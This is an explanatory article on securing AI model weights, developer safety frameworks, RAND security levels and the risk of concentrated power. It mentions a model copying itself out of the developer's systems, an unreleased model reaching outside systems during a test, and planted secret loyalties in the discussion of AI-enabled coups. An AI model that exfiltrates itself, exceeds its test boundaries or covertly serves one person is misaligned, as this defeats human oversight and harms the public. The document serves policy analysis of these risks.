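# Model Weight Security and the Concentration of AI Power

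## What is weight security, and when do AI developers call for more of it?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A modern language model consists of a fairly short program, which specifies a long series of multiplications and additions, and a huge list of weights, which determine what those calculations produce. During training, the developer runs vast amounts of text and practice tasks through the program and repeatedly adjusts each weight to improve the results. Nearly everything the finished model can do depends on these weights. Weight security is the set of measures a developer uses to protect them from theft, leaks, tampering and unauthorised use.

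Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, which all build models at or near the frontier, have each published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities call for which safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. At higher thresholds, the companies generally call for better weight security, because someone who stole a very capable model could do a great deal of damage with nobody monitoring its use. Critics worry that, if the protection works, the strongest models will stay with the developer, or with a few people inside it.

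The critics worry about power concentration, in which a small group gains economic, political or military power that others can no longer check. The group might be a company, a government, or a handful of people inside either one. Exclusive access is a narrower idea, meaning that one actor, or a very small group, can use capabilities that nobody else can match. Exclusive access alone doesn't amount to concentrated power, since a company could have sole use of the world's best model for designing proteins and still answer to courts, customers and regulators. It becomes more worrying when the capability is general, such as the ability to automate most research or to break into most computer systems.

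### What a thief gets

The weights are stored as a set of files. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive small enough for a coat pocket. Training such a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing alone, but copying it costs almost nothing, and the copy performs just as well as the original.

A stolen copy of a model's weights is more useful than a paid account to someone with bad intentions. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they run filters and monitoring on their own servers to catch what the refusals miss. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) justifies weight security on the ground that anyone who obtains the weights may be able to remove the safeguards and use the model's dangerous capabilities. The filters stay on the developer's servers, and a modest amount of further training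 can remove the refusals. The thief then has a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and the developer can't switch it off.

Someone who steals a model's weights still needs specialised chips with enough memory to hold them in order to run the model at a useful speed. If each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, two terabytes of weights fill ten chips before any calculation starts. A criminal gang could rent ten such chips. A state that wanted thousands of copies working at once, on research or on cyberattacks, would need a large data centre. Google takes this into account when it considers the most dangerous models, and worries about thieves with enough computing resources to use them.

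Someone who steals a model also doesn't get the organisation around it. Google expects that when AI speeds up AI research, the gain will come from systems of models built into a company's workflows rather than from a model alone, and it counts this as a reason against the most expensive protections at that stage. A stolen copy is therefore nearly as useful as the original to somebody who wants help with a weapon or a break-in, but rather less useful to somebody who wants to become a leading AI developer.

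Theft is the main concern but not the only one. An intruder who can alter the weights might plant hidden behaviour in a model that millions of people use. Google also lists the possibility of a model copying itself out of the developer's systems.

### The RAND levels

The usual scale for measuring weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. The report sorts attackers into five classes by skill, money and time, and pairs each class with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. A developer reaches a level when its defences would probably stop an attacker of the matching class.

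| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 | Strong login checks, up-to-date software |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for an opening | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encryption, access according to job, weights only on company servers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | About ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Few copies on closely watched systems, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme |
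| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated weights, hardened data centres, chips that keep data encrypted during use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Fully isolated networks, purpose-built hardware, tight caps on outgoing data |

Up to SL3, much of weight security is access control. The developer cuts the number of people who can access the weights, makes them prove who they are, and prevents any one person from moving a copy alone. At SL4 and SL5, the developer has to assume that some of these controls will fail, because a state agency may already be inside the network. The defence then relies more on physical limits. If the only line out of a data centre carries one megabyte a second, copying out two terabytes of weights takes about 23 days,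 even if the intruder uses the line's full capacity, while ordinary text answers pass through easily. RAND also imagined hardware modelled on the sealed devices that banks use for cryptographic keys. Once loaded, the weights could never be taken out, and the device would only answer queries.

In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would require help from the national security community. An agency running a top-priority operation, the kind of attacker SL5 is meant to stop, may know of flaws in commercial chips and software that the vendors haven't found. It may also tamper with equipment before delivery, or bribe or threaten staff. A company can't solve this by buying better commercial products, because the attacker may be able to compromise those too. It would need intelligence on what hostile agencies are doing, government-style staff vetting, and hardware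 that isn't on the market.

That judgement seems to have held. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the AI governance research group GovAI, that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy in early 2026, regards SL5 security as impossible for now. Anthropic (2026) says that by April 2026 it had nonetheless launched "moonshot" research projects to find unusual ways to protect weights against the best-resourced attackers in the world.

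It is hard to say where any developer stands on the lower part of the scale, because the frameworks mostly set goals and RAND never meant its lists of measures as a standard for auditors. Google notes this and adopts only RAND's goals and principles. The best public detail is about the protections Anthropic calls ASL-3. In October 2024, Anthropic said it planned to require employees who wanted access to weights to give a reason, use a hardware key and get a colleague's approval. Access would be temporary. Company computers would run only approved software. Anthropic would also plant fake model weights as bait for intruders and sweep its offices for listening devices.

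In May 2025, however, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 must stop. RAND includes insiders among the attackers for SL3, so Anthropic's standard falls short of SL3 on that point. Anthropic explained in its policy's changelog that the biological-weapons danger it had in mind required many people to have access to an unguarded model. A trick that let anyone get past the model's refusals seemed more likely to provide that access than a theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

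### What the frameworks ask for

Anthropic and Google both use the RAND levels. Anthropic does so in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google does so in version 3.1 of its framework, from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (revised April 2026) describe security in the companies' own terms.

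| Developer | Threshold | Weight security at that threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | ASL-3 protections or better | Company's own plan |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons; automated research | Roughly SL4 | Recommendation to the industry |
| Google | Serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation | SL2 plus extra measures ("SL2+") | Recommendation, with exceptions |
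| Google | AI research speeds up substantially | SL3 | Recommendation, with exceptions |
| Google | Full automation of AI research | SL4 | Recommendation, addressed to the whole field |
| OpenAI | "High" capability | A list of controls, with no RAND level | Company requirement |
| OpenAI | "Critical" capability | Not yet specified in 2025; development halts until it is | Company requirement |
| Meta | "High" risk | Tighter access to weights, protection against theft and tampering | Company measure, with no level named |
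| Meta | "Critical" risk | Tighter access to weights | Only as far as feasible and commercially practicable |

The security level depends on who would gain from stealing the model and whether they could do it. Google argues that a model able to help people build biological weapons would help low- and medium-resourced groups most, and that those groups are unlikely to manage a theft on the scale of a crime syndicate's. It therefore chooses SL2+, which adds measures against insiders and well-funded criminals: background checks, a team dedicated to insider risk, and round-the-clock incident response. Google also chooses SL2+ for cyberattack capabilities, though it grants that well-resourced states might want such a model. It argues that automated defence and social adaptation would reduce the harm from a theft, while tighter security would slow innovation. This looks like the weakest step in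 its reasoning, since SL2+ does not cover attacks by states.

Anthropic, unlike Google, distinguishes between help with known kinds of weapon and help with novel ones. For known kinds, it is concerned about users with a basic science degree and recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. For novel weapons, it compares the model with the few hundred specialists who could now design one, and is concerned about programmes with millions of dollars to spend. Such a programme might also be able to steal the model's weights, so Anthropic recommends roughly SL4. It adds that the right level of security depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible system of shared rules.

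Both companies reserve their highest security demands for models that can do AI research. Google's SL4 applies once a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Anthropic's threshold is met when models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost, or when the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. The reasoning is that a thief with enough chips could use such a model to build a stronger one and soon reach every other dangerous capability on the list. In the same entry, Anthropic recommends limits on insiders up to and including the chief executive, and would let developers under a shared safety regime stop treating one another as threats to their weights.

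OpenAI ties security to two tiers of model capability. For a model with High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, it requires controls including layered defences, minimal access rights, approval by several people for changes to critical systems, continuous monitoring and outside audits. The company refers to general security standards such as ISO 27001 and FedRAMP, the American government's scheme for approving cloud services. None of those standards has a grade for an attacker with a billion dollars, so it is difficult to compare OpenAI's High with a RAND level. The Critical tier covers, among other things, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI listed no controls for this tier, but undertook to halt further development until it had specified them.

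Meta promises tighter access to weights at both of its upper thresholds, but at the higher one it commits to preventing theft and tampering only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Its 2026 revision also changed the rule for Critical risk from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta openly says that the strictest protection is incompatible with active development, because it would keep a developer's own researchers from working on the model. Other companies mention this problem mostly as slowing innovation.

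### How much of this binds anyone

Developers have made few binding commitments to meet RAND security levels. Google calls its levels recommendations and may proceed without meeting them in several cases. It may do so if it judges its existing security adequate, for instance because that security matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google also holds that the levels do little good for society unless the entire field adopts them. This argument has some merit, because if three developers hold equally dangerous models, a thief will target the least secure one.

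OpenAI's wording is the firmest because it says what the company will "require". But OpenAI enforces its own rules. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk, although the board can reverse that decision. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is tied more closely to law. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how the company meets California's AI transparency act and the European Union's code of practice. It lists encryption, approval by several people, access logs and limits on how fast anyone can query unreleased weights. The same list applies to every tier of risk. The commitment to increase security as risk rises is therefore in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as going beyond what the law demands.

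In *Path to Astra*, a notice of 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed its model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that tier. OpenAI was already monitoring all uses, including in training, in which Astra acts on its own over many steps, and it planned to recommend security controls to the outside organisations that would run the riskier tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test, OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned training run of one type. It was also preparing a new version of its framework. Most of these steps are meant to contain a model that might misbehave. They overlap with weight security, because a sealed environment also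 makes theft harder, but they don't set a standard for how hard the weights should be to steal. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, shows that the company was still working out how to codify the safety documentation it wants before each major training run.

Anthropic separates its promises from its recommendations most openly, listing them in two columns of the same table. In the column for its own plans, it promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or something at least as strong. At the automated-research threshold, it adds the moonshot security projects and complete logs of its internal AI development, which its AI systems would search for signs of trouble. SL4 appears only in the column of recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following unilaterally.

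### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy presented stronger security as a step the company would take before going further, and Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. Version 3.0 (24 February 2026) dropped that language. In the policy's introduction, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective-action problem: if one developer pauses to build defences while others press on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its influence and its ability to do safety research.

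Williams and Freund compared the old and new policies and found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protections but had weakened its promises for the future. SL4, the basis for the old policy's next security standard, became a recommendation. Anthropic now starts from weaker protections and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead, whereas under the old policy it started from strong protections and could relax them if competitors didn't match them.

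The old promise was weaker than many readers thought. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones, so every commitment was already conditional on paper. The promise also gave the company a reason to overlook its own progress, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would require very costly security or even a pause.

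Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third. They also value the new risk reports, which cover models used only inside the company as well as public ones. But they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return, and they note that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

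Their case for candour is persuasive as far as it goes, but outsiders have lost a way to hold a developer to account. If a developer has promised to stop unless it can reach SL4, outsiders have a date on which to ask whether it has reached it, which they don't have if the developer only recommends SL4 to everybody.

A conditional promise remains in an appendix to the policy. It applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then require a strong argument, along the lines of its industry recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will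 match or exceed their overall standard. Under either condition, security near SL4 could become an obligation again. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies.

### Whether any framework has a threshold for power concentration

None of the four companies has a threshold for the harm of a small group holding power. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and its Frontier Governance Framework covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation comes closest because it includes election interference, but OpenAI is concerned there with people using its models for influence campaigns. Meta covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control.

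The developers' definitions of serious harm make the omission hard to repair. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A group that used AI to make itself unaccountable without bloodshed or economic loss would not meet that definition. Meta's test for catastrophe is slightly broader because it includes devastating and potentially irreversible effects of any kind. But it also requires that the harm be either immediate or impossible to remedy, and Meta leaves many gradual harms to other parts of the company.

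Google comes closer in its reasons for securing models that accelerate AI research. It argues that a thief who stole such a model could damage society's ability to adapt to and govern powerful AI, with long-lasting consequences.

Anthropic's entry on automated research comes closest to setting a threshold for power. It covers fields in which fast progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now the company tests only for AI research. It asks developers to show that outside users, thieves, malicious insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but not that the balance of power would remain intact if the developer kept the capability secure and used it alone.

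## How could better security concentrate power?

Better security could concentrate power by keeping a very capable model out of everyone's hands except the developer's. The argument has four premises:

1. As models become more capable, developers protect their weights more tightly.
2. Tighter protection makes unauthorised copying harder, and it also reduces the number of people who may use the model freely.
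3. The developer, or at least its leadership, keeps full use of the model.
4. Anyone with sole use of strong enough capabilities will find it easier to seize power.

If all four are true, tighter security makes it easier for a developer, or a few people inside one, to gain power that others can't check. This can happen even if nobody is planning a takeover when the developer adopts the security measures. Each measure may be a sensible response to the risk of theft, and the danger may appear only later, when somebody realises what they could do with a model that nobody else has.

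The argument also depends on the assumption that no rival has an equally good model and that the developer isn't selling the same capabilities to everyone. If a model has a hundred million users and three equal competitors, even perfect security doesn't give anyone exclusive access to its capabilities.

People can mostly check the premises about security and access against company policies and working practices, although they also depend on companies continuing to behave this way as models improve. The premise about seizing power is a prediction, because nobody has yet taken over a country with the help of AI. The people who worry most about this are thinking of systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking.

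### Does security rise with capability?

In 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared developers' published safety policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eleven developers whose policies cover weight security. Nine of those developers also set capability thresholds. Google accepts that the security it recommends at its highest threshold may slow innovation substantially.

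Pressure for tighter security also comes from outside the companies. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society which security projects mattered most. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first, hardware that protects weights while a model is running ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights ranked eighth. Some of the authors disclose a commercial interest in such work, but the ranking is consistent with the developers' own policies.

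In practice, companies are further behind. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage argues that companies tighten security gradually because they can't adopt measures that halve the speed of their research or drive their researchers to a competitor. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* also predicts that protecting against top state attackers will slow safety research as well as capabilities research. AI Lab Watch, a site that scrutinises developers' safety plans, judges that those plans call for only SL3 or SL4 for powerful AI and that companies will probably fall short of even that.

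Security is likely to rise with capability, but it may not rise fast enough to keep out the best-resourced thieves. If it doesn't, it would still shut out criminals and smaller rivals, but a capable state could break the developer's exclusive access whenever it made the effort.

### Theft, release and staff access

A developer locking down a model makes three decisions, each of which shuts out different people: how hard the weights should be to steal, whether to offer the model to outsiders, and which of its own employees may use it. People often talk about these as a single decision.

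| Decision | Who loses access | Exclusivity it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights from theft | Hostile states, criminals, dishonest rivals and staff | None by itself, but it stops a theft from ending exclusivity that already exists |
| Decline to release the model | Customers, outside researchers and the public | The company has capabilities that outsiders lack |
| Limit which employees may use it | Most of the company's staff | A few insiders have capabilities that their colleagues lack |

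A developer can protect its weights very well and still sell access to the model through a controlled service, which is known as structured access. Customers then get much of what the model can do, though they face refusals and monitoring that may not apply to the developer's own staff. A developer can also withhold a model that it protects badly, and have exclusive access until somebody steals the weights. Protection from theft therefore doesn't create exclusive access, and some complaints about security are actually about a decision not to release a model.

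The decisions are still hard to separate in practice, because the same dangerous capability gives a developer a reason for all of them. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) acknowledged this when they presented the first version of Google's policy in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, writing that its security and deployment measures might "reduce the broad accessibility of capabilities".

Some protections against copying also restrict ordinary use. An outsider who can't steal the weights may try distillation, training another model on the first one's answers until it acquires similar abilities. The SL3 measures in RAND (2024) include limits on how many queries each account can send, to make distillation harder. These limits would also restrict a customer with an honest reason for sending millions of queries.

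Inside the company, protecting the weights from theft overlaps even more with restricting staff. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with authorised access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. For SL5, RAND also proposes supervising everyone with physical access.

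However, a person can use a model without being able to read its weights, by sending it questions through software that returns answers but never hands over the underlying files. RAND says that most uses don't require flexible access to the full weights, and that tightly designed interfaces can ease much of the conflict between security and productivity. A company could in principle let only 20 people near the weights while 5,000 employees used the model every day. To argue that weight security concentrates power, one must therefore show that few people can use the model, or can use it without guardrails, and not just that few can access the weights.

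Some of OpenAI's security measures also reduce the number of people with access. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that employees may work only on projects for which they have specific clearance, a practice called "information tenting". OpenAI tightened its security after accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. Tenting makes spying harder, but it also leaves fewer colleagues who could notice if somebody misuses a project.

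### How a small group could gain exclusive access

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest account of exclusive access in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, an AI strategy research institute. They expect access to the best AI to narrow as fewer organisations stay at the frontier and fewer people within each project get to use its strongest models.

Cost is one reason to expect fewer AI projects. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Building a model is expensive but serving another customer is cheap, and industries with that cost structure tend towards monopoly. A government could also merge projects for security reasons. The first project with AI that automates AI research might improve its models much faster than anyone else. Any project that gets ahead might extend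 its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them.

Being ahead gives a project exclusive access only if it keeps its best capabilities to itself. Forethought thinks a leading project will do so, because abilities such as weapons research and advanced hacking are too dangerous to release. It expects the public to get less dangerous abilities after a delay. In 2025, developers were already using models internally for months before releasing them. A few months may not matter much at an ordinary pace of progress, but if AI systems are doing the research, the model inside the company could be far better than anything outside it. Security concerns could lengthen the delay.

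In 2025, many employees within a project could use "helpful-only" models, which have few guardrails, and they needed strong models to do their jobs. Forethought expects companies to restrict this access as models become more dangerous. A chief executive might escape the restrictions, though, by demanding unrestricted, unmonitored use in the name of productivity or reducing legal liability. Heads of state and military leaders could make the same demand on national security grounds. Employees would find it hard to stop these leaders, who also influence who gets computing power and so could run many more copies of a model than colleagues who nominally had the same access.

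National security is already a reason for giving one institution early access to AI models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes a US executive order that provides for a "voluntary" government preview of certain models before any other trusted partner sees them. Such a preview is very different from one official having private use of a model, and it also means that the developer isn't the only party that knows what the model can do.

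If AI systems replaced most of a company's researchers, the company could lose its main practical reason for giving many people access to its models, and a few senior people could run the project by themselves. They might also conceal how capable the models were, since in April 2025 nobody required developers to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. Concealment has become somewhat harder since then, at least at Anthropic, whose risk reports now cover internal models.

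A developer can usually keep full use of its model without doing anything special. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (August 2025), Davidson told the podcast host Daniel Filan that AI companies will have exclusive access by default, whereas a president would have to intervene heavily in development to get it. Rules on internal use can also be light. Google's framework, for example, requires safeguards against misuse of dangerous capabilities for external deployment but not for internal deployment. Google judges that background checks, access restrictions and similar baseline controls are enough to address insider misuse at its current thresholds. For models that accelerate AI research, it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal uses.

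Very strict security could also constrain a company's leaders. If a company supervised everyone with access to the weights, including the chief executive, its security would limit the person Forethought worries about most. Forethought recommends strong information security, provided that it holds against senior executives. The premise that a developer's leaders keep full use of the weights therefore depends on how the company applies its rules.

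### Why rivals with equal AI would act as a check

A group with sole use of the best AI could turn it into power in several ways. Forethought describes a company that secretly designs and builds its own weapons, a small group that hacks into a military's automated systems, and a head of state who uses superhuman political advice to dismantle constitutional limits. A plotter might not need to control most of the armed forces, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when the others did not intervene.

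Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, explained to Filan how a minority can win a coup. Soldiers want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting one another, so a coup succeeds when enough of them expect it to. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that the army already supports them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, it may become true. Someone who could hack military communications, or the AI system that officers rely on for advice, could shape soldiers' expectations much more effectively than plotters with a radio station.

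Seizing power with AI is harder when rivals have equally capable AI, because they can use it to detect or counter the attempt. A second company that was as good at hacking might find and repair the flaws that the first hoped to exploit. An opposition party with equally good political advice could recognize a plan to remove checks on the president. If two developers each supplied half of an automated army, neither could count on controlling all of it.

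Equality between AI projects matters especially for finding secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes a model serve one person while it appears to serve its users. Forethought thinks auditors could miss them if the developer's AI were much better than their own. If one project were far ahead of the others, it might be the only organisation with the expertise to inspect its own models. If several projects were at a similar level, their systems could monitor one another.

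Rivals with equally good AI are sometimes little protection against a coup. A president who persuades the army to deploy robots that obey only the president doesn't need better AI than anyone else. Davidson thinks this could be enough for a coup by itself, because the president can claim legal authority over the military and controls the machines. Competing companies couldn't simply install their own software on government robots.

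By contrast, Davidson finds it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access alone would allow a head of state to stage a coup. The obvious use would be to get advice on placing loyal AI systems in the army and the civil service. Without those systems in place, the head of state would need something like a secret complex of automated factories making new weapons, a scenario that assumes much more about what superintelligent AI could do.

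A company would face other obstacles. It would have to hide its models' loyalty to it, perhaps for years, and a better testing method invented later could expose the plot. It would also have to keep control of hundreds of specialised military systems while contractors and security officers looked for flaws. Davidson expected AI to learn strategic planning later than coding or mathematics, because developers can check answers in those fields quickly and automatically, while a political plan may take years to succeed or fail.

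Exclusive access therefore seems to raise the chance of a takeover by an unknown amount, but does not seem sufficient to cause one. A takeover through hacking is less speculative than it was when Forethought wrote, because OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026. The case for superhuman political strategy still rests mostly on extrapolation.

### How much longer security can keep a capability exclusive

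Protection from theft affects the exclusivity window, the time during which only one developer has a given capability. The simple calculation below uses invented figures to illustrate by how much.

Suppose that a developer has a lead of L months, after which a rival will match it independently. In each month there is a chance h that someone steals the weights, and a theft ends the developer's exclusive access from the following month. The developer is certain to have the capability alone in the first month. It has it alone in the second month with probability 1 − h, in the third with probability (1 − h)², and so on. Adding up these probabilities over L months gives the expected length of the window:

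(1 − (1 − h)^L) / h

| Lead | Expected window with 10% monthly theft risk | Expected window with 1% monthly theft risk | Gain from better security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.7 months | 5.9 months | 1.2 months |
| 12 months | 7.2 months | 11.4 months | 4.2 months |
| 24 months | 9.2 months | 21.4 months | 12.2 months |

A rival six months behind will catch up soon whatever happens, and security delays it by only about five weeks, compared with a year for a rival two years behind. Tight security therefore does little to concentrate power when a developer is only slightly ahead. The greater concern is strong security combined with something else that keeps rivals behind for years, such as AI research that speeds itself up or a shortage of chips.

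The biggest problem with this model is that it treats any theft as the end of exclusivity. A theft normally adds only one more holder, and the public still has no access. If a foreign intelligence agency copies the weights and keeps quiet, two powerful organisations have the AI model instead of one, and the legislature, courts and citizens of the developer's own country are no better placed to resist a takeover. How far the second holder would restrain the first depends on who it is. After a public leak, by contrast, anyone with suitable hardware can use the AI model. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable AI models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

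Even if a model's weights leaked publicly, many people who could download them couldn't serve the model at a useful scale. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recommends running its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 64 or more specialised chips. A stolen copy also goes out of date as the developer improves the original, so one theft may shorten the developer's lead without ending it.

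The monthly chance of theft is also unknown. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. This might mean that theft is rare, that nobody had tried very hard, or that the most skilled thieves weren't caught. A 10% monthly risk implies about a 72% chance of at least one theft within a year, so 10% is a pessimistic figure for any single developer if the public record is reasonably complete.

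The length of the lead and the risk of theft also aren't independent. Strict security shortens the developer's lead by slowing its research, but it may also lengthen the lead by blocking distillation and the theft of research ideas. A longer lead makes the weights a better target. The developer could also end the window at any time by selling the capability to others. The calculation treats the company as a single holder, so it doesn't distinguish between a model that thousands of employees can use and one that only the chief executive can use.

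### Do secure weights encourage a race?

Better security might encourage people to race to build powerful AI long before anyone has a dominant model. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues this by comparing two extremes. If anyone could steal any trained model, nobody would gain a commercial or military advantage by paying to train one, and only a philanthropic group would bother. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AI as capable as people could dominate all the others, so everyone would have a strong incentive to get there first. Between these extremes, each improvement in security makes the race more attractive.

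Better security also gives countries a stronger reason to race by making it worse to lose. A country that expects to steal its rival's model has less need to come first. If it can't steal the model, losing may leave it facing an opponent with AI that it has no means of matching.

Judging by the figures in the table, secure weights make winning more valuable mainly for competitors who already expect the winner to stay ahead for a long time. If the winner expects a two-year lead, cutting the monthly theft risk from 10% to 1% more than doubles the time it can expect to have the model to itself. With a six-month lead, that time increases by only about a quarter.

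*Hot Take* also acknowledges that investors put $40 billion into OpenAI in a single funding round, even though states could probably steal models from leading companies. Its own argument implies that this risk should discourage investment. One likely explanation is that a commercial developer can make money even if someone else has a copy of its model. A foreign agency that steals a chatbot won't usually take its customers, and a thief would struggle to sell the copy openly in countries that enforce the developer's rights. The argument about the prize is more convincing for governments than for investors, because governments may care a great deal about whether a rival has the same military capability.

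A strong reply is that expected theft can also drive a race. AI Lab Watch argues that if a model that greatly speeds up AI research can be stolen immediately, its developer can't give much priority to safety without being overtaken. Suppose a developer is a year ahead and wants to spend six months testing its model before using it to build the next one. It can do that and stay ahead if its weights are secure. Otherwise, a less cautious competitor may steal the model and use those six months to overtake it. The developer's best protection is then to keep developing new models without pausing, so that any stolen model is soon out of date.

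Security can have both effects because they occur at different times. It raises the stakes while the outcome of the race is still open, and gives the leader room to slow down once it is ahead. Which effect matters more depends partly on how the leader would use its lead. A company that wanted to dominate its rivals could use a secure lead to get further ahead. Anthropic, by contrast, has promised to delay a model that can automate AI research, but the promise applies only while the company has a significant lead, which a single theft could end.

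## If weights were easier to steal, who would gain power?

A foreign intelligence agency would be the most likely to gain power, followed at some distance by organised criminals. Defenders of weight security make this their main reply to the argument that such security concentrates power. Theft could end a developer's monopoly, which the monopoly's critics might welcome, but it wouldn't spread power evenly, because few people can steal a well-protected model and fewer still can make full use of it.

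As a developer's security weakens, the most capable states on RAND's scale of attackers are the first who can steal its model weights. Lone hackers can do so only once security is much weaker. Courts, newspapers and opposition parties aren't on the scale, and they get a copy only if a thief publishes one.

Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, guessed in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that most developers were between SL2 and SL3, which would mean a talented gang could steal their weights. He gave the example of Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers who got into the chipmaker Nvidia by tricking people and stole source code and 71,000 employee usernames and passwords. States can break into much harder targets. Chinese state hackers took many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter, partly by breaking into less secure contractors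 first.

Leading states also have an advantage in hardware, though others can get around the limits on their access. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* (2026) describes criminal networks that used hacked freight accounts and fake identities to steal the equipment. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announces charges against three people accused of diverting high-performance servers to China in breach of export controls. Even so, a few stolen servers wouldn't be enough for a gang to run a research programme.

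### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued forcefully for tighter security in 2024. His worst case was the theft of a model that could do the work of AI researchers, just as its developer was about to use it to build something much stronger. China could then do the same, even if it had been far behind. The two sides would have to race, and neither could risk stopping for safety work. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for getting safety right, but one or two months would leave none.

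In the short run, Aschenbrenner was even more worried about what he called algorithmic secrets, the research ideas that let a developer train a better model on the same chips. He estimated that these could be worth as much to a rival as having at least ten times the computing hardware. Thousands of people at the laboratories knew them, and an employee could leak one without copying a file. Stealing the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would have helped China little by comparison.

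Companies complain that strict security would slow them down. Aschenbrenner answered that a 10% slowdown hurts a company whose rivals don't share it, but does little harm to a country if all its companies do. The country would do research at 90% of its previous pace and keep the results, instead of giving them all away. But no single company has enough reason to go first, and Aschenbrenner concluded that companies could keep out a determined state only with government help. Ladish made a similar point about incentives, guessing that security at the top RAND level might take a third of an AI company's budget.

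Parts of Aschenbrenner's account are now out of date. He predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in the middle of 2026. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say whether he was right, because a successful theft by a state may never come to light. American officials did accuse Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation (Rozen and Vicens, 2026, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology*), but distillation doesn't require a break-in. Aschenbrenner also complained that laboratories protected themselves like ordinary start-ups. Laboratories now publish security goals, and the FBI ranks the protection of their technology among its highest counterintelligence priorities. However, Gekker and colleagues still judge that state threats exceed what any company can handle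 alone.

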